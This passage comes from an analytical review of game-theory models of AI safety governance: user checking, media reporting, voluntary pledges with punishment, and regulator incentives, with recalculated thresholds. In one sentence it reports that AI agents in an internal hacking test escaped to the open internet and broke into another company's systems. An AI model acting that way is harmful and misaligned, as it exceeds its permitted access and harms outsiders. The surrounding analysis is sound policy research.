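They then tried 1,172,286 starting mixes of users and developers at the standard values, and 38.6% of these ended in universal defection, with unsafe developers and no adoption. Every mix has equal weight in that figure, including mixes in which most users refuse AI products from the start, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a real market would collapse.

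Cooperation averaged 0.54 across all starting mixes. This measure is the mean of the share of developers that are safe and the share of encounters in which the user adopts, so it also counts adopting an unsafe product as cooperation. A market of unsafe developers and blind adopters would score 0.5. If collapsed markets score zero and the rest cycle around the point above, where the measure is 0.87, the overall average should be about 0.53, close to the published figure. On the same assumptions, about half of all developers are safe on average.

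The equations printed in the paper include a factor of one minus the strategy's share, which the standard replicator equation lacks. This factor can't change whether safe developers are gaining or losing ground, so it doesn't affect the threshold for checking users. But it can change how fast each side responds, and therefore which starting mixes collapse. It may also explain why cooperation survives in the published simulations up to a checking price of about 0.35. By the payoff table, checking at any price above 0.21 always earns less than either refusing or adopting blindly, so under the standard equation checking users would die out.

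Finite populations can recover from a collapse through mutation. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues started simulations with all 100 users and 50 developers defecting, and set mutation rates of 1 in 100 for users and 1 in 50 for developers. The simulated markets consistently reached high levels of cooperation.

Chance helps them a great deal in the simulations. These use the Fermi rule with β = 1, so a developer has a 0.48 probability of copying a rival that earns 0.1 less. Each run also gives a developer about 3,000 occasions to change its strategy, far more than any company will have. As in the race model, a real industry could therefore take a very long time to recover by chance.

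### Customers who come back

Each encounter in this model is a single decision, but people use the same AI product repeatedly. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same circle of researchers, models a user who meets the same developer ten times. Each check lowers the user's payoff. Some users check every time and stop adopting when they find the product unsafe. Others check only one time in four after three safe rounds in a row. Bashir and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring, so a blind adopter is a user who trusts completely.

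Repeated use barely changes the share of users who must check. In their standard case, a developer earns 4 from adoption, safety costs 0.5 and an unsafe developer pays a penalty of 0.1. A developer then does better by being safe if at least 11% of users check and the rest adopt blindly. The formula for single encounters gives 12.5% for the same payoffs and a media accuracy of 0.9. The required share is lower than the media model's 31% mainly because safety costs an eighth of the developer's revenue here instead of a quarter.

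Free-riding also survives because occasional checking, though cheaper than constant checking, still costs more than no checking in a safe market. Bashir and colleagues find that safe development with full adoption is stable only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. Without a penalty, it is unstable, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also found.

When the penalty is too small, the outcome depends on the cost of checking. In simulations that start from an equal mix of strategies, developers become safe when this cost is low and swing between safe and unsafe when it is 0.5. At a cost of 1, users first adopt without checking to avoid the cost, developers exploit them, and adoption collapses.

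Bashir and colleagues repeated the exercise with simulated players that learn by trial and error instead of copying others. Safety held up at higher checking costs than before. When the players tried a random strategy 1% of the time, safety collapsed at a checking cost of 2. When they did so 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost. Constant experimentation keeps a few users checking even when checking isn't worth its cost, which is enough to deter many developers from being unsafe.

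A similar fix would work in the media model. If at least 31% of users checked even when it wasn't worthwhile for them, for example because their employer required it, safe development would always earn more and the cycle would stop. The other users could then adopt without checking and do no damage.

### Commentators who work for their reputation

In the media model, users pay for investigations and outlets are fixed in their habits. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, treat commentators as players with interests of their own. A commentator can investigate developers properly or save the expense and guess. Regulators are players too, and can choose whether to do their job. (In a second model, commentators investigate the regulators instead.)

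Safe development without an active regulator is stable in the first model if two conditions hold:

c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w) and c_P < b_P.

The first condition is that commentators do better by investigating than by not investigating. Investigating has a cost c_I, a correct recommendation brings a reputational benefit b_I, and a wrong one brings a reputational loss c_w. The paper's text and its payoff table define p_w differently. The stability conditions follow from the table, where p_w is the probability that a commentator who doesn't investigate gives a wrong recommendation. A commentator who is wrong loses c_w and misses out on b_I, so investigating is better when c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w).

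The second condition is that a developer's cost of safety, c_P, is less than its whole revenue from adoption, b_P. Safety is then more profitable, because every user follows the recommendations and investigators are always right, so an unsafe developer sells nothing. The formula for the media model gives the same condition if every user checks and q = 1.

The values that Balabanova and colleagues use include p_w = 0.5 and c_w = 1. With these, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile at any positive reputational benefit, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds 9. In their simulations, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases when being right brings little benefit and being wrong does little harm.

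Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found no stable safe state, but Balabanova and colleagues found one because the users in their model have fewer options. These users can follow the recommendations or refuse AI products, but they can't adopt them blindly. They also give up nothing to get recommendations, so they have no reason to stop listening.

Adding blind adopters would probably undo the stability. In a fully safe market, a blind adopter would earn as much as a user who follows free and perfect recommendations, so blind adopters could spread by chance and shrink the commentators' audience. If investigations cost 0.5 and b_I = 1, they stop being worthwhile once fewer than half of all users listen, and developers would then no longer have to fear accurate reports.

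As in the media model, the market can also get stuck without safe developers. If unsafe products leave users worse off than no product, a market with no investigations, no adoption and no safe developers is stable. A safe market can last under the two conditions, but they don't explain how an unsafe market would become safe.

### Language models in the same roles

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the roles. They gave each model a description of the situation and the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, then had it choose once between "Option A" and "Option B". They used neutral labels so that words such as "trust" wouldn't influence the choice.

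When commentators could investigate developers, the results largely matched the evolutionary model. Commentators investigated when the reputational benefit was high enough. When there was no benefit, a larger loss for being wrong made them more careful. Developers were mostly safe, users always adopted, and regulators never regulated. When commentators could investigate only regulators, developers were less often safe, and regulators still mostly did not regulate, contrary to the model's predictions.

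This early result comes from two language models that newer ones have long since superseded. Each player decided once, knowing all the payoffs, and could not copy others or learn. The test therefore indicates that these language models responded to incentives much as the theory assumes, but it is not evidence about the cycle, which needs many rounds of copying. Users also had no reason to refuse a product, because even an unsafe one brought them a small gain.

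### Biased and conflicting reports

Outlets in the media model make honest mistakes that favour nobody. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that much real coverage is too enthusiastic or too critical, and that biased outlets may be more profitable. They propose a future version in which an outlet starts with a fixed opinion of all developers and changes it only if an investigation uncovers the truth.

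The existing payoffs allow a rough calculation. Suppose an investigation succeeds 80% of the time. An outlet that otherwise guesses at random is right 90% of the time overall, which is the standard accuracy. When an investigation fails, an enthusiastic outlet would always recommend the developer, and a hostile one would always warn against it.

| If the investigation fails, the outlet | Users who must check at a gap of 0.10 | Checking is the best choice when the share of safe developers is |
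|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 31% | 41% to 82% |
| recommends the product | 31% | 46% to 84% |
| warns against the product | 31% | 31% to 80% |

The share of users who must check doesn't change, because a safe developer's advantage depends only on how often investigations succeed. But an enthusiastic outlet makes a collapse more likely than a hostile one does, because users stop using it when 46% of developers are still safe, whereas they keep using the hostile outlet until only 31% are.

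Bias does much more damage when it replaces investigation. If investigations succeed only 40% of the time, 63% of users have to check, whichever way the outlet leans. Favouritism towards particular companies is also worse than a general leaning, because a company that can count on good coverage has no reason to be safe.

The model also lets each user consult only one outlet. If three independent outlets are each right 70% of the time and a user follows the majority, the user is right 78% of the time, and the share of users who must check falls from 63% to 44%. But three reports may cost three times as much, and outlets that repeat the same story make the same mistakes, so the second and third reports add nothing. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave open how users would deal with contradictory reports.

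### Harm to people who are not users

Reputation works in these models because an unsafe product hurts the person who adopts it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give the examples of a health app that misinforms a patient and a chatbot that leaks its users' conversations. They exclude harm to others, such as copyright violations, biased decisions against minority groups or political polarisation, and say that including it would require a substantially different model.

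The formula for the average share of safe developers gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that an unsafe product always does harm of 0.80, but only part of it falls on the user:

| Part of the harm that falls on the user | User's own loss | Average share of safe developers in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 82% |
| Half | 0.40 | 65% |
| A quarter | 0.20 | 36% |
| Less than about a seventh | below 0.11 | 0% |

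In the last row, a report costs more than the losses it prevents. Users who care only about their own payoff stop checking and adopt everything, so developers have no reason to be safe.

Bashir and colleagues reach the same outcome through a different mechanism. If an unsafe product still leaves its users better off than no product, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, then unsafe development with full adoption is stable. Better journalism wouldn't help, because users would keep adopting the product even if they knew it was unsafe. The same can be true of the disaster risk in the race models. If a disaster would harm millions of people who never used the product, each customer bears only a tiny part of the expected harm and has almost no selfish reason to pay for a report.

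## The view that pledges with penalties for breaking them are enough

An unsafe developer's competitors have more reason to punish it than customers who bear little of the harm, because the competitors lose the race to it. In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments, developers can promise one another to work safely. Those that refuse may take whatever risks they like, and only those that promise and then cheat face a penalty. Han and colleagues conclude that this arrangement gives developers the best joint outcome at every level of risk in a short race. They don't think promises alone would achieve this. Either the rival that kept its word or an outside institution has to punish the cheats.

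### Five strategies

Before the race starts, each of two developers decides whether to pledge that it will work safely in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. Developers choose among five strategies:

- An honest refuser does not pledge and develops unsafely.
- A safe refuser does not pledge either, but develops safely anyway.
- A pledge-breaker pledges and then develops unsafely.
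- A lenient pledger keeps its word but does nothing about a rival that cheats.
- A punisher keeps its word and punishes a rival that cheats.

Lenient pledgers and punishers are safe only while a pledge is in force. If the rival refuses to pledge, they develop unsafely too.

Speed decides a short race, so punishment in this model reduces speed. From the round after its first offence, a pledge-breaker's speed falls from s to s − s_β. A rival that punishes it also slows down, from 1 to 1 − s_α. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) introduced this form of punishment in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They suggest that a developer could slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

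Han and colleagues compare cheap and costly punishment, with an unsafe speed of 1.5 and a race of 100 rounds:

| | Punisher's speed | Pledge-breaker's speed | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | the punisher, after about 142 rounds |
| Costly (s_α = 1, s_β = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | the pledge-breaker, after about 198 rounds |

An unpunished pledge-breaker would finish in 67 rounds. Costly punishment delays it a great deal, but the punisher has to stop its own work to do this and never finishes.

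The other parameters keep the standard values of the baseline race. At a risk of 0.6, which lies in the dilemma zone, they give the following earnings per round, leaving out the cost of pledging:

| | Against a punisher | Against an honest refuser | Against a pledge-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A punisher earns | 51 | 30.8 | 72 if punishment is cheap, −1 if costly |
| An honest refuser earns | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
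| A pledge-breaker earns | 1.7 if punishment is cheap, 21.8 if costly | 30.8 | 30.8 |

An honest refuser earns 30.8 against every developer in this table because both sides are unsafe whenever it takes part. A punisher earns the same against refusers and more against other punishers, so copying favours punishers. The tie against refusers holds at any risk, so punishers have the advantage whenever two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, which is at any risk above 0.33. Without pledges, copying favours safety only above 0.78. A pledge that lapses when the rival refuses therefore removes the dilemma zone between 0.33 and 0.78, as long as nobody breaks it.

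### Results in each zone

In the innovation zone, where risk is below 0.33, honest refusers dominate the simulations whether punishing sets the punisher back a little or a lot. At a risk of 0.2, two refusers earn 61.6 each, while two punishers earn 51 each.

Being able to refuse a pledge prevents over-regulation here. Han and colleagues also simulate punishment of all unsafe developers, as if everyone had been made to pledge. If punishing does little harm to the punisher, safe development then spreads across much of the innovation zone. At a risk of 0.2, a punisher that slows an unsafe rival wins the whole prize and earns about 72 a round, while the rival earns less than 2. Developers therefore tend to copy the punisher, although they would jointly earn more if all were unsafe. With voluntary pledges, an unsafe developer can avoid punishment by not pledging, so punishers lose their advantage.

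Han and colleagues see another benefit in pledges. An authority that punished all unsafe development would need to know whether the risk was above or below 0.33, and early in a technology's life nobody has the data. Under a pledge system, developers sort themselves by refusing to pledge when refusing benefits them.

But developers in the model can sort themselves only because they copy one another based on average earnings, which already include the losses from disasters. An industry would have to go through many races, and some disasters, to learn those averages. If the disaster is rare or happens only once, developers could see refusers doing well for years and copy them even when the risk is far above 0.33.

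Pledges help most in the lower part of the dilemma zone, where punishers dominate, joined by some pledge-breakers if punishing greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff. Han and colleagues find that at a risk of 0.6, voluntary pledges lead to less unsafe development than punishing everyone does, for most combinations of s_α and s_β. At 0.75 and 0.9, safe development prevails under both systems. These results also hold when developers respond more weakly or more strongly to differences in payoff.

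The simulations favour safe refusers in the upper part of the dilemma zone and in the compliance zone, but the payoffs suggest that punishers should do better. At a risk of 0.9, two punishers earn 51 each, as do two safe refusers. When a punisher meets a safe refuser, no pledge is in force, so the punisher develops unsafely and earns 15.2 while the refuser earns 0.6. Punishers should therefore be risk-dominant unless pledging lowers their payoff a great deal. The discrepancy hardly matters for safety, because a population of either type develops safely.

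Results are similar when an outside institution replaces the model's punishers. The institution slows developers that break their pledge, while those that keep it stay at full speed. Developers that honestly refuse to pledge again go unpunished and prevail when risk is low. Reducing a pledge-breaker's speed by 0.5 instead of 1 leads to more unsafe development in the dilemma zone. When s = 1.5, the weaker penalty only slows a pledge-breaker to the speed of a safe developer, and at higher s the pledge-breaker stays ahead.

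The institution in this model detects every broken pledge and costs nothing to run. Han and colleagues leave for future work the problem of keeping its costs down.

### Why pledge-breakers survive weak punishment

In the table for a risk of 0.6, a punisher's earnings against its own kind and against pledge-breakers add up to 123 if punishing takes little from its own earnings, compared with about 32 for a pledge-breaker. If punishing takes a lot, the totals are 50 and 52.6, so copying slightly favours breaking the pledge. Above a risk of about 0.62, copying favours keeping it. Even when punishing takes a lot, it reduces a pledge-breaker's earnings, but it also lowers the punisher's so much that few developers copy the punisher.

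The option to refuse a pledge openly gives a population of pledge-breakers a way back to safety. Pledging lowers a developer's payoff, so when nobody keeps their pledges, a developer that openly refuses to pledge earns more than the others and spreads. Punishers can then spread among the refusers, because they lose nothing against them except what they give up by pledging. Among pledge-breakers, a lone punisher would have earned −1 while the others earned 30.8.

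Pledges are also vulnerable to lenient pledgers, who can replace punishers by chance, like the contributors in the common-pot game who don't punish. At a risk of 0.6, breaking the pledge becomes profitable once lenient pledgers make up about 83% of all pledgers if punishing lowers the punisher's payoff only a little, or 75% if it lowers it a lot. An institution removes this problem because whether it punishes doesn't depend on which strategies developers copy.

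Punishers in the model also notice every breach. Suppose instead that a pledge-breaker either gets caught after its first round or escapes. If punishers give up little to punish and the risk of disaster is 0.6, copying favours punishers over pledge-breakers when at least 31% of pledge-breakers get caught. At a risk of 0.4, the figure rises to 54%, because breaking a pledge is more rewarding when disasters are rarer. If punishers give up a lot and the risk is 0.7, it is 62%. These rates are hard to reach for rivals that can't see inside each other's laboratories.

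When punishing a rival does the punisher little harm, developers also have a motive to make false accusations. A punisher earns 72 a round from a rival that cheats but only 51 from one that keeps its word, because slowing the cheater down lets the punisher win the whole prize. The model rules out abuse by allowing punishment only after a real breach. Han and colleagues mention in the earlier paper that a developer might slow down a competitor for its own gain, for example with a cyberattack. Whether a breach has occurred can also be a matter of interpretation. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, in which the company called the wording ambiguous and no independent body could settle the matter before release.

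### Joint pledges and public promises

Many safety commitments by AI companies are public promises that one company makes on its own. The pledge in the model differs because it exists only if both companies make it, and it gives each the right to punish the other.

The difference matters most when the rival refuses to pledge. In the model, a pledger then races unsafely and earns 30.8 at a risk of 0.6. At the same risk, a company that has promised the public to be safe whatever its rivals do would earn 0.6, and its rival 61. Such a company is in the position of a safe developer in the original race, so copying favours it over an unsafe refuser only at risks above 0.78. A penalty for breaking the promise makes the company more likely to keep it but does not slow a rival that made no promise.

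Han and colleagues also tried a version in which some pledgers stay safe even if their rival refuses. Overall safety was similar, but the punishers still developed unsafely when a rival refused, so the result doesn't show that unconditional promises would work.

A public promise that lapses unless competitors match it would be closer to the model. It would also give the public less assurance, because if one competitor refused, every developer would be released from its promise.

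With more than two developers, this becomes harder to avoid. In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, the members of a group go ahead with a joint project only if enough of them commit, and those who commit but don't contribute have to compensate the others. In a race for a single prize, any such threshold has a drawback. With five developers, a pledge that requires all of them lets any one veto it, while a pledge that requires only four lets the fifth develop unsafely and take the prize. Han and colleagues expect their results to carry over to larger groups but leave pledges among several developers to future work.

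Reputation might replace formal penalties. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2023) study a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and can promise each other to cooperate. Nobody is fined for breaking a promise. Instead, other players observe and judge how each player acts, but only when both players in the pair have promised. If one offers to promise and the other declines, neither has an obligation.

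The most successful strategy is to promise only to partners with a good reputation and to cooperate only under a joint promise. In the standard simulations, players cooperate more than 70% of the time in almost all cases where they gain more from cooperation than they give up to make the promise.

The outcome is not stable, though. Observers sometimes mistake cooperation for cheating, so cautious players turn away some honest partners and lose the gains from working with them. Players who make promises to anyone avoid this loss and spread. Cheats then exploit them, until cautious players do better again. Cooperation therefore declines when the gains from it are very large compared with the cost of promising. The decline is much sharper when observers are wrong 5% of the time rather than 1%.

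A cheat in this model loses future partners, which is a serious penalty in a population of 100 where everyone keeps meeting new people. The penalty would be much weaker in a race among a handful of developers, where the cheat may win a decisive prize before anyone can shun it. Large gains also weaken cooperation in the model, and the prize in the AI race is very large.

Han and colleagues distinguish their proposal from soft law, such as guidelines and codes of conduct, which governments can't enforce directly. Under their proposal, developers accept in advance sanctions for cheating, which the paper describes as a voluntary form of "hard law". They suggest using legal contracts and think the institution behind them would probably have to be international. According to *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins*, legal commitments usually state their terms more precisely than informal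 promises do, and a court can make a party deliver what it promised instead of only penalising it. Precise terms would help with disputes about what counts as a breach. But a contract needs at least two parties, and rivals that agree on how fast to work may violate competition law.

### Paying developers to join and to comply

Pledges can fail because developers don't make them or don't keep them. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) argues that getting participants to join is as important as getting them to comply. Two studies from 2025 examine how an institution should spend a limited budget on these goals. Neither models the AI race, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

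*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models two firms that do best if they adopt different technologies, one of which is more profitable. The firms can pledge to adopt different technologies, and the one that gets the more profitable technology then compensates the other. An institution has a budget for each firm, and spends part of it on rewarding firms that pledge and the rest on rewarding those that keep their pledge or punishing those that break it.

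The best way to split the budget between joining and compliance depends on how much a firm gains by cheating. In one version of the game, two firms that keep the pledge earn 2.5 each, and a firm that takes the better technology and pays no compensation earns 4.5. A budget of 1 can't offset that gain of 2, so coordination stays low however the institution divides the money. If it uses rewards, every shift of money from compliance to joining makes the result worse. In the other version, cheating brings only 0.5 extra, and coordination stays close to its maximum until more than 90% of the reward budget goes to joining.

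The AI race resembles the first version. At a risk of 0.6, a developer that breaks its pledge and goes unpunished earns about 10 more per round than one that keeps its pledge. Paying companies to sign would achieve little unless the institution could first make breaking the pledge unprofitable.

Ogbo and colleagues conclude that rewards consistently work better than punishments, but their simulations show this only when the whole budget goes to compliance. When part of it goes to joining, the ranking varies. In the version with little temptation, rewards produce up to 31 percentage points more coordination, but punishments produce up to 11 points more for some budgets. In the other version, punishments are ahead by up to 7.5 points.

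*Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* reports an experiment with human participants that gives some support for fines. People mostly cooperated even when the fines were too small to make cooperation the profitable choice, while rewards alone led to only small improvements. The paper suggests that even a small fine may draw attention to misbehaviour. The copying models leave this effect out because their players respond only to payoffs.

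*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) adds the option to leave after pledging. This makes players slightly more willing to pledge, but most of them then leave, and cooperation falls almost to zero as soon as pledging has a small cost. If an institution rewards only players who pledge and cooperate, cooperation becomes widespread once the reward exceeds about 0.75, where mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player. If it also rewards players who pledge and then leave, some pledge only to collect the reward.

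The same question would arise if a government rewarded AI companies for keeping a safety pledge. It would have to decide whether to reward only companies that complete a risky project safely or also those that cancel one. Song and Han find that the more generous rule can raise total payoffs when the budget is small and leaving is valuable. In their game, however, the interaction ends for both players when one leaves. A developer that leaves a race lets its rival win, so fewer developers would leave.

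*The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013), from outside this circle of researchers, reaches a more favourable result about voluntary participation. It shows that penalties large enough to keep a cooperative group cooperating, but too small to make a group of defectors cooperate, eventually lead to cooperation if people can choose whether to join. But here too, those who stay out leave the joint enterprise altogether, whereas a developer that honestly refuses to pledge stays in the AI race and competes for the prize.

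The developers in all these pledge models are equally capable. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) instead models commitments among organisations defending themselves against cyberattacks when some of them can't afford advanced AI tools. Such inequality would also matter in a race, because a developer that is far behind gains little from a pledge that keeps everyone in the same order.

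### Harm to people outside the race

The claim that pledges lead to the best outcome at every level of risk leaves out harm to outsiders, as does the joint payoff in the baseline race. In the earlier paper, Han and colleagues defend this by arguing that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users, whereas everyone shares the risk of climate change. *Humans Are More Diverse* keeps the same assumption in its race, where a disaster wipes out the income and prize of the company that took the risk.

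AI development can also harm outsiders. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability gained access to the open internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

A simple extension, which is not in the paper by Han and colleagues, adds such harm to their model. Let H be the total harm to outsiders if unsafe development ends in disaster, measured in the same units as the prize B. Two safe developers produce B over W rounds. Two unsafe ones finish in W/s rounds and produce B with probability 1 − p_r, or harm of H with probability p_r. With a large prize, safety gives the higher joint benefit, now including outsiders, if

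B/W > (s/W) × ((1 − p_r)B − p_r H), which means p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + H/B).

For s = 1.5, the threshold falls as the harm grows:

| Harm to outsiders, compared with the prize | Safety is jointly better above a risk of |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Half the prize | 0.22 |
| Equal to the prize | 0.17 |
| Three times the prize | 0.08 |
| Ten times the prize | 0.03 |

The developers don't bear H, so their behaviour doesn't change. Honest refusers still have the advantage over punishers at any risk below 0.33. So if the harm equals the prize, the pledge system permits harmful development at all risks between 0.17 and 0.33. At a risk of 0.25, two unsafe developers together earn about 13 a round more than two safe ones, but the expected harm to outsiders is 37.5 a round. In the model without H, this is beneficial risk-taking that regulation ought not to suppress.

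Outsiders may also benefit from faster development, for example if it brings a medical treatment sooner. If a successful race is worth G to them, B + G replaces B in the formula. With G and H both equal to the prize, the threshold is 0.22. Such benefits can raise the threshold towards 0.33 but never above it. If a disaster harms anyone else, the innovation zone is therefore always smaller than Han and colleagues calculate.

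The formula assumes that a race can cause at most one disaster. If each unsafe developer could cause its own disaster, the expected harm from two of them would double. The conditional pledge would then have a further drawback for outsiders, because when one developer refuses it, the other becomes unsafe too.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would align their interests with everyone else's. But in this model, an unsafe developer already loses everything it has earned when a disaster happens, so it would have nothing left to compensate anyone. Developers would have to pay before the disaster, for instance through insurance premiums or fines for unsafe work, and this would have to include developers that never pledged.

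## The view that a regulator must punish unsafe development

A developer that never pledges escapes every penalty in the pledge model. A regulator with authority over all developers could still punish it, and could also make it pay for harm to people outside the race. But a penalty works only if it outweighs what a developer gains by skipping precautions, and somebody has to impose it. In several models from the same circle of researchers, the regulator's motives are the weak point.

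### Punishing unsafe developers or rewarding safe ones

Before they studied pledges, Han and colleagues let safe developers use the same punishment, which slows both sides, against every unsafe rival. Although competitors do the punishing, the results also indicate what a regulator's penalties might do, because no developer can opt out of the punishment.

Punishment can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. With the standard values of the baseline race, including an unsafe speed of 1.5, the payoffs give these thresholds:

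| Punishment slows both developers by | Copying favours punishers over unsafe developers above a risk of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 |

In the last row, neither developer finishes the race. Such wasteful punishment still works because a safe developer has almost nothing to lose against an unsafe rival. It would earn 0.6 a round without punishing and loses 1 a round if it stops the race, while the rival loses the whole prize. Han and colleagues point out that in ordinary models of cooperation, punishment helps only if it hurts the punisher much less than the offender.

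Punishment that slows the punisher only a little can deter unsafe development even when developers would earn more from it, as the comparison with pledges showed. If punishing takes 0.3 from the punisher's speed and 1 from the unsafe rival's, copying favours punishers at every level of risk. This includes zero risk, where two unsafe developers would earn 77 each and two punishers earn 51 each. A regulator loses no speed when it punishes, so it can easily go too far in the same way. Any penalty that leaves unsafe developers slower than safe ones makes copying favour safe development even when there is no risk.

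Rewards work differently. A rewarding developer is safe and helps safe rivals, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. This raises the rival's speed by s_β and lowers its own by s_α. With a large prize, copying favours rewarders over unsafe developers if

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α) / (3s).

If the help speeds up the recipient only as much as it slows the helper, the threshold stays at 0.78. With s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, it falls to 0.44. Rewarders displace unsafe developers, but they never last. Ordinary safe developers accept help and give none, so they earn more and displace the rewarders. In the dilemma zone, unsafe developers then return.

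In the simulations, punishment reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards do, unless giving a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient far more. But rewards cause no over-regulation. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and penalties the stronger tool where people can recognise a high risk early, as with new aircraft or medical products. A government could fund rewards from taxes so that they would not disappear when developers free-ride, but the model does not test this.

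### Why a regulator would enforce the rules

A regulator has a budget and interests of its own, especially if it is a private audit firm to which a government has delegated the work. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators as three populations, each of which copies its own most successful members. Users adopt or refuse, developers are safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or shirk. If the user adopts, the payoffs are:

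| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | enforces | b_U = 4 | b_P − c_P = 3.5 | b_R − c_R = 3.5 |
| Safe | shirks | b_U = 4 | b_P − c_P = 3.5 | b_R = 4 |
| Unsafe | enforces | εb_U = 4ε | b_P − u = 2.5 | b_R − c_R − k = 3 |
| Unsafe | shirks | εb_U = 4ε | b_P = 4 | b_R = 4 |

The developer earns b_P if the user adopts its product, pays c_P if it develops safely, and loses u if a regulator punishes it. The regulator receives funding b_R only if the user adopts. It pays c_R to enforce the rules and a further k if it punishes an offender. An unsafe product gives the user a fraction ε of the normal benefit, and ε is negative if the product does more harm than good. If the user doesn't adopt, a safe developer still pays c_P and an enforcing regulator still pays c_R, but all other payoffs are zero.

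A regulator always does better by shirking, which saves it 0.5 when the developer is safe and 1 when the developer is unsafe. Raising the penalty u has no effect because no regulator imposes it, so developers become unsafe. Users then adopt unsafe products if ε is positive and adopt nothing if it is negative.

The first remedy that Alalawi and colleagues try is a bounty, which the government pays a regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. Enforcement then pays if

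share of users who adopt × share of developers that are unsafe × (bounty − k) > c_R.

Suppose that the bounty exceeds k by 1.5 and that everyone adopts. Regulators then do better by enforcing while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe while more than a third of regulators enforce. Once fewer than a third of developers are unsafe, regulators catch too few offenders to cover their costs and start shirking. When fewer than a third of regulators enforce, developers become unsafe again until enforcement is profitable and the cycle restarts.

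As in the media model, a higher penalty doesn't raise average safety while the cycle lasts. Under the replicator equation, the payoffs imply that, on average over a full cycle, two-thirds of developers are safe and one-third of regulators enforce. Doubling the penalty halves the average share of regulators that enforce and still leaves a third of developers unsafe. Doubling the regulator's gain from catching an unsafe developer, from 1.5 to 3, raises the average share of safe developers to 83%.

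Even this partial success requires users to keep adopting. From some starting mixes, the market ends with no adoption, no enforcement and no safe developers. In simulations of finite populations, nobody adopted if unsafe products did more harm than good, however large the bounty.

### Paying regulators while nothing goes wrong

A bounty pays a regulator for catching failures but not for preventing them. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) look for a payment that would keep regulators working after developers have become safe. They study a regulatory market, as proposed by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must use licensed private regulators to show that they meet the targets.

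In the standard case, a high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6 and earns 1 less than a low-quality one, which catches nobody. Companies see a regulator's quality before they decide how to behave. A company that gets caught has to slow down to half the safe speed.

Bova and colleagues compare a bounty with what they call a vigilant incentive. Under the vigilant incentive, every regulator receives a payment g, and the government takes it back if it discovers an unsafe company that the regulator missed. With g = 1.2, regulators earn:

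| Companies are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, low-quality regulators always earn more than high-quality ones. A bounty above 1.67 would attract high-quality regulators while companies were unsafe, but once companies became safe in response, the regulators would have no unsafe companies left to catch. Bova and colleagues compare the result to the credit rating agencies that let new risks go relatively unnoticed before the financial crisis of 2007–08.

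When companies adapt to the quality of their regulator, the vigilant incentive makes high-quality regulation more profitable than low-quality regulation, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of quality, which is 1 here. In the simulations, the incentive greatly reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone but does not eliminate it. If companies become safe regardless of who regulates them, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2. Regulators then shift toward low quality, and unsafe companies can return.

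A government regulator that has the same detection rate and can't shirk does better on safety, eliminating unsafe development throughout the dilemma zone. Bova and colleagues still favour the regulatory market, because the government regulator also punishes companies in the innovation zone. Private regulators mostly stop investing there, since they can't deter unsafe development and would lose their payments.

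That preference depends heavily on ignoring harm to outsiders. Bova and colleagues suggest a risk of about 50% and a speed advantage of 4 for language models such as GPT-3, as an example of where regulation would do more harm than good. At that speed advantage, the dilemma zone runs from 0.75 to 0.92, so a 50% chance of disaster counts as a risk worth taking in the model. If a disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the prize is worth, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, and the same risk would be too high. In their own extension, over-regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough.

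The vigilant incentive also depends on the government being able to find the failures its regulators missed. If it found only half of them, a low-quality regulator would keep half of its payments on average, and g would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need strong monitoring of their own, and they see the market as a complement to it.

### Users and journalists who watch the regulator

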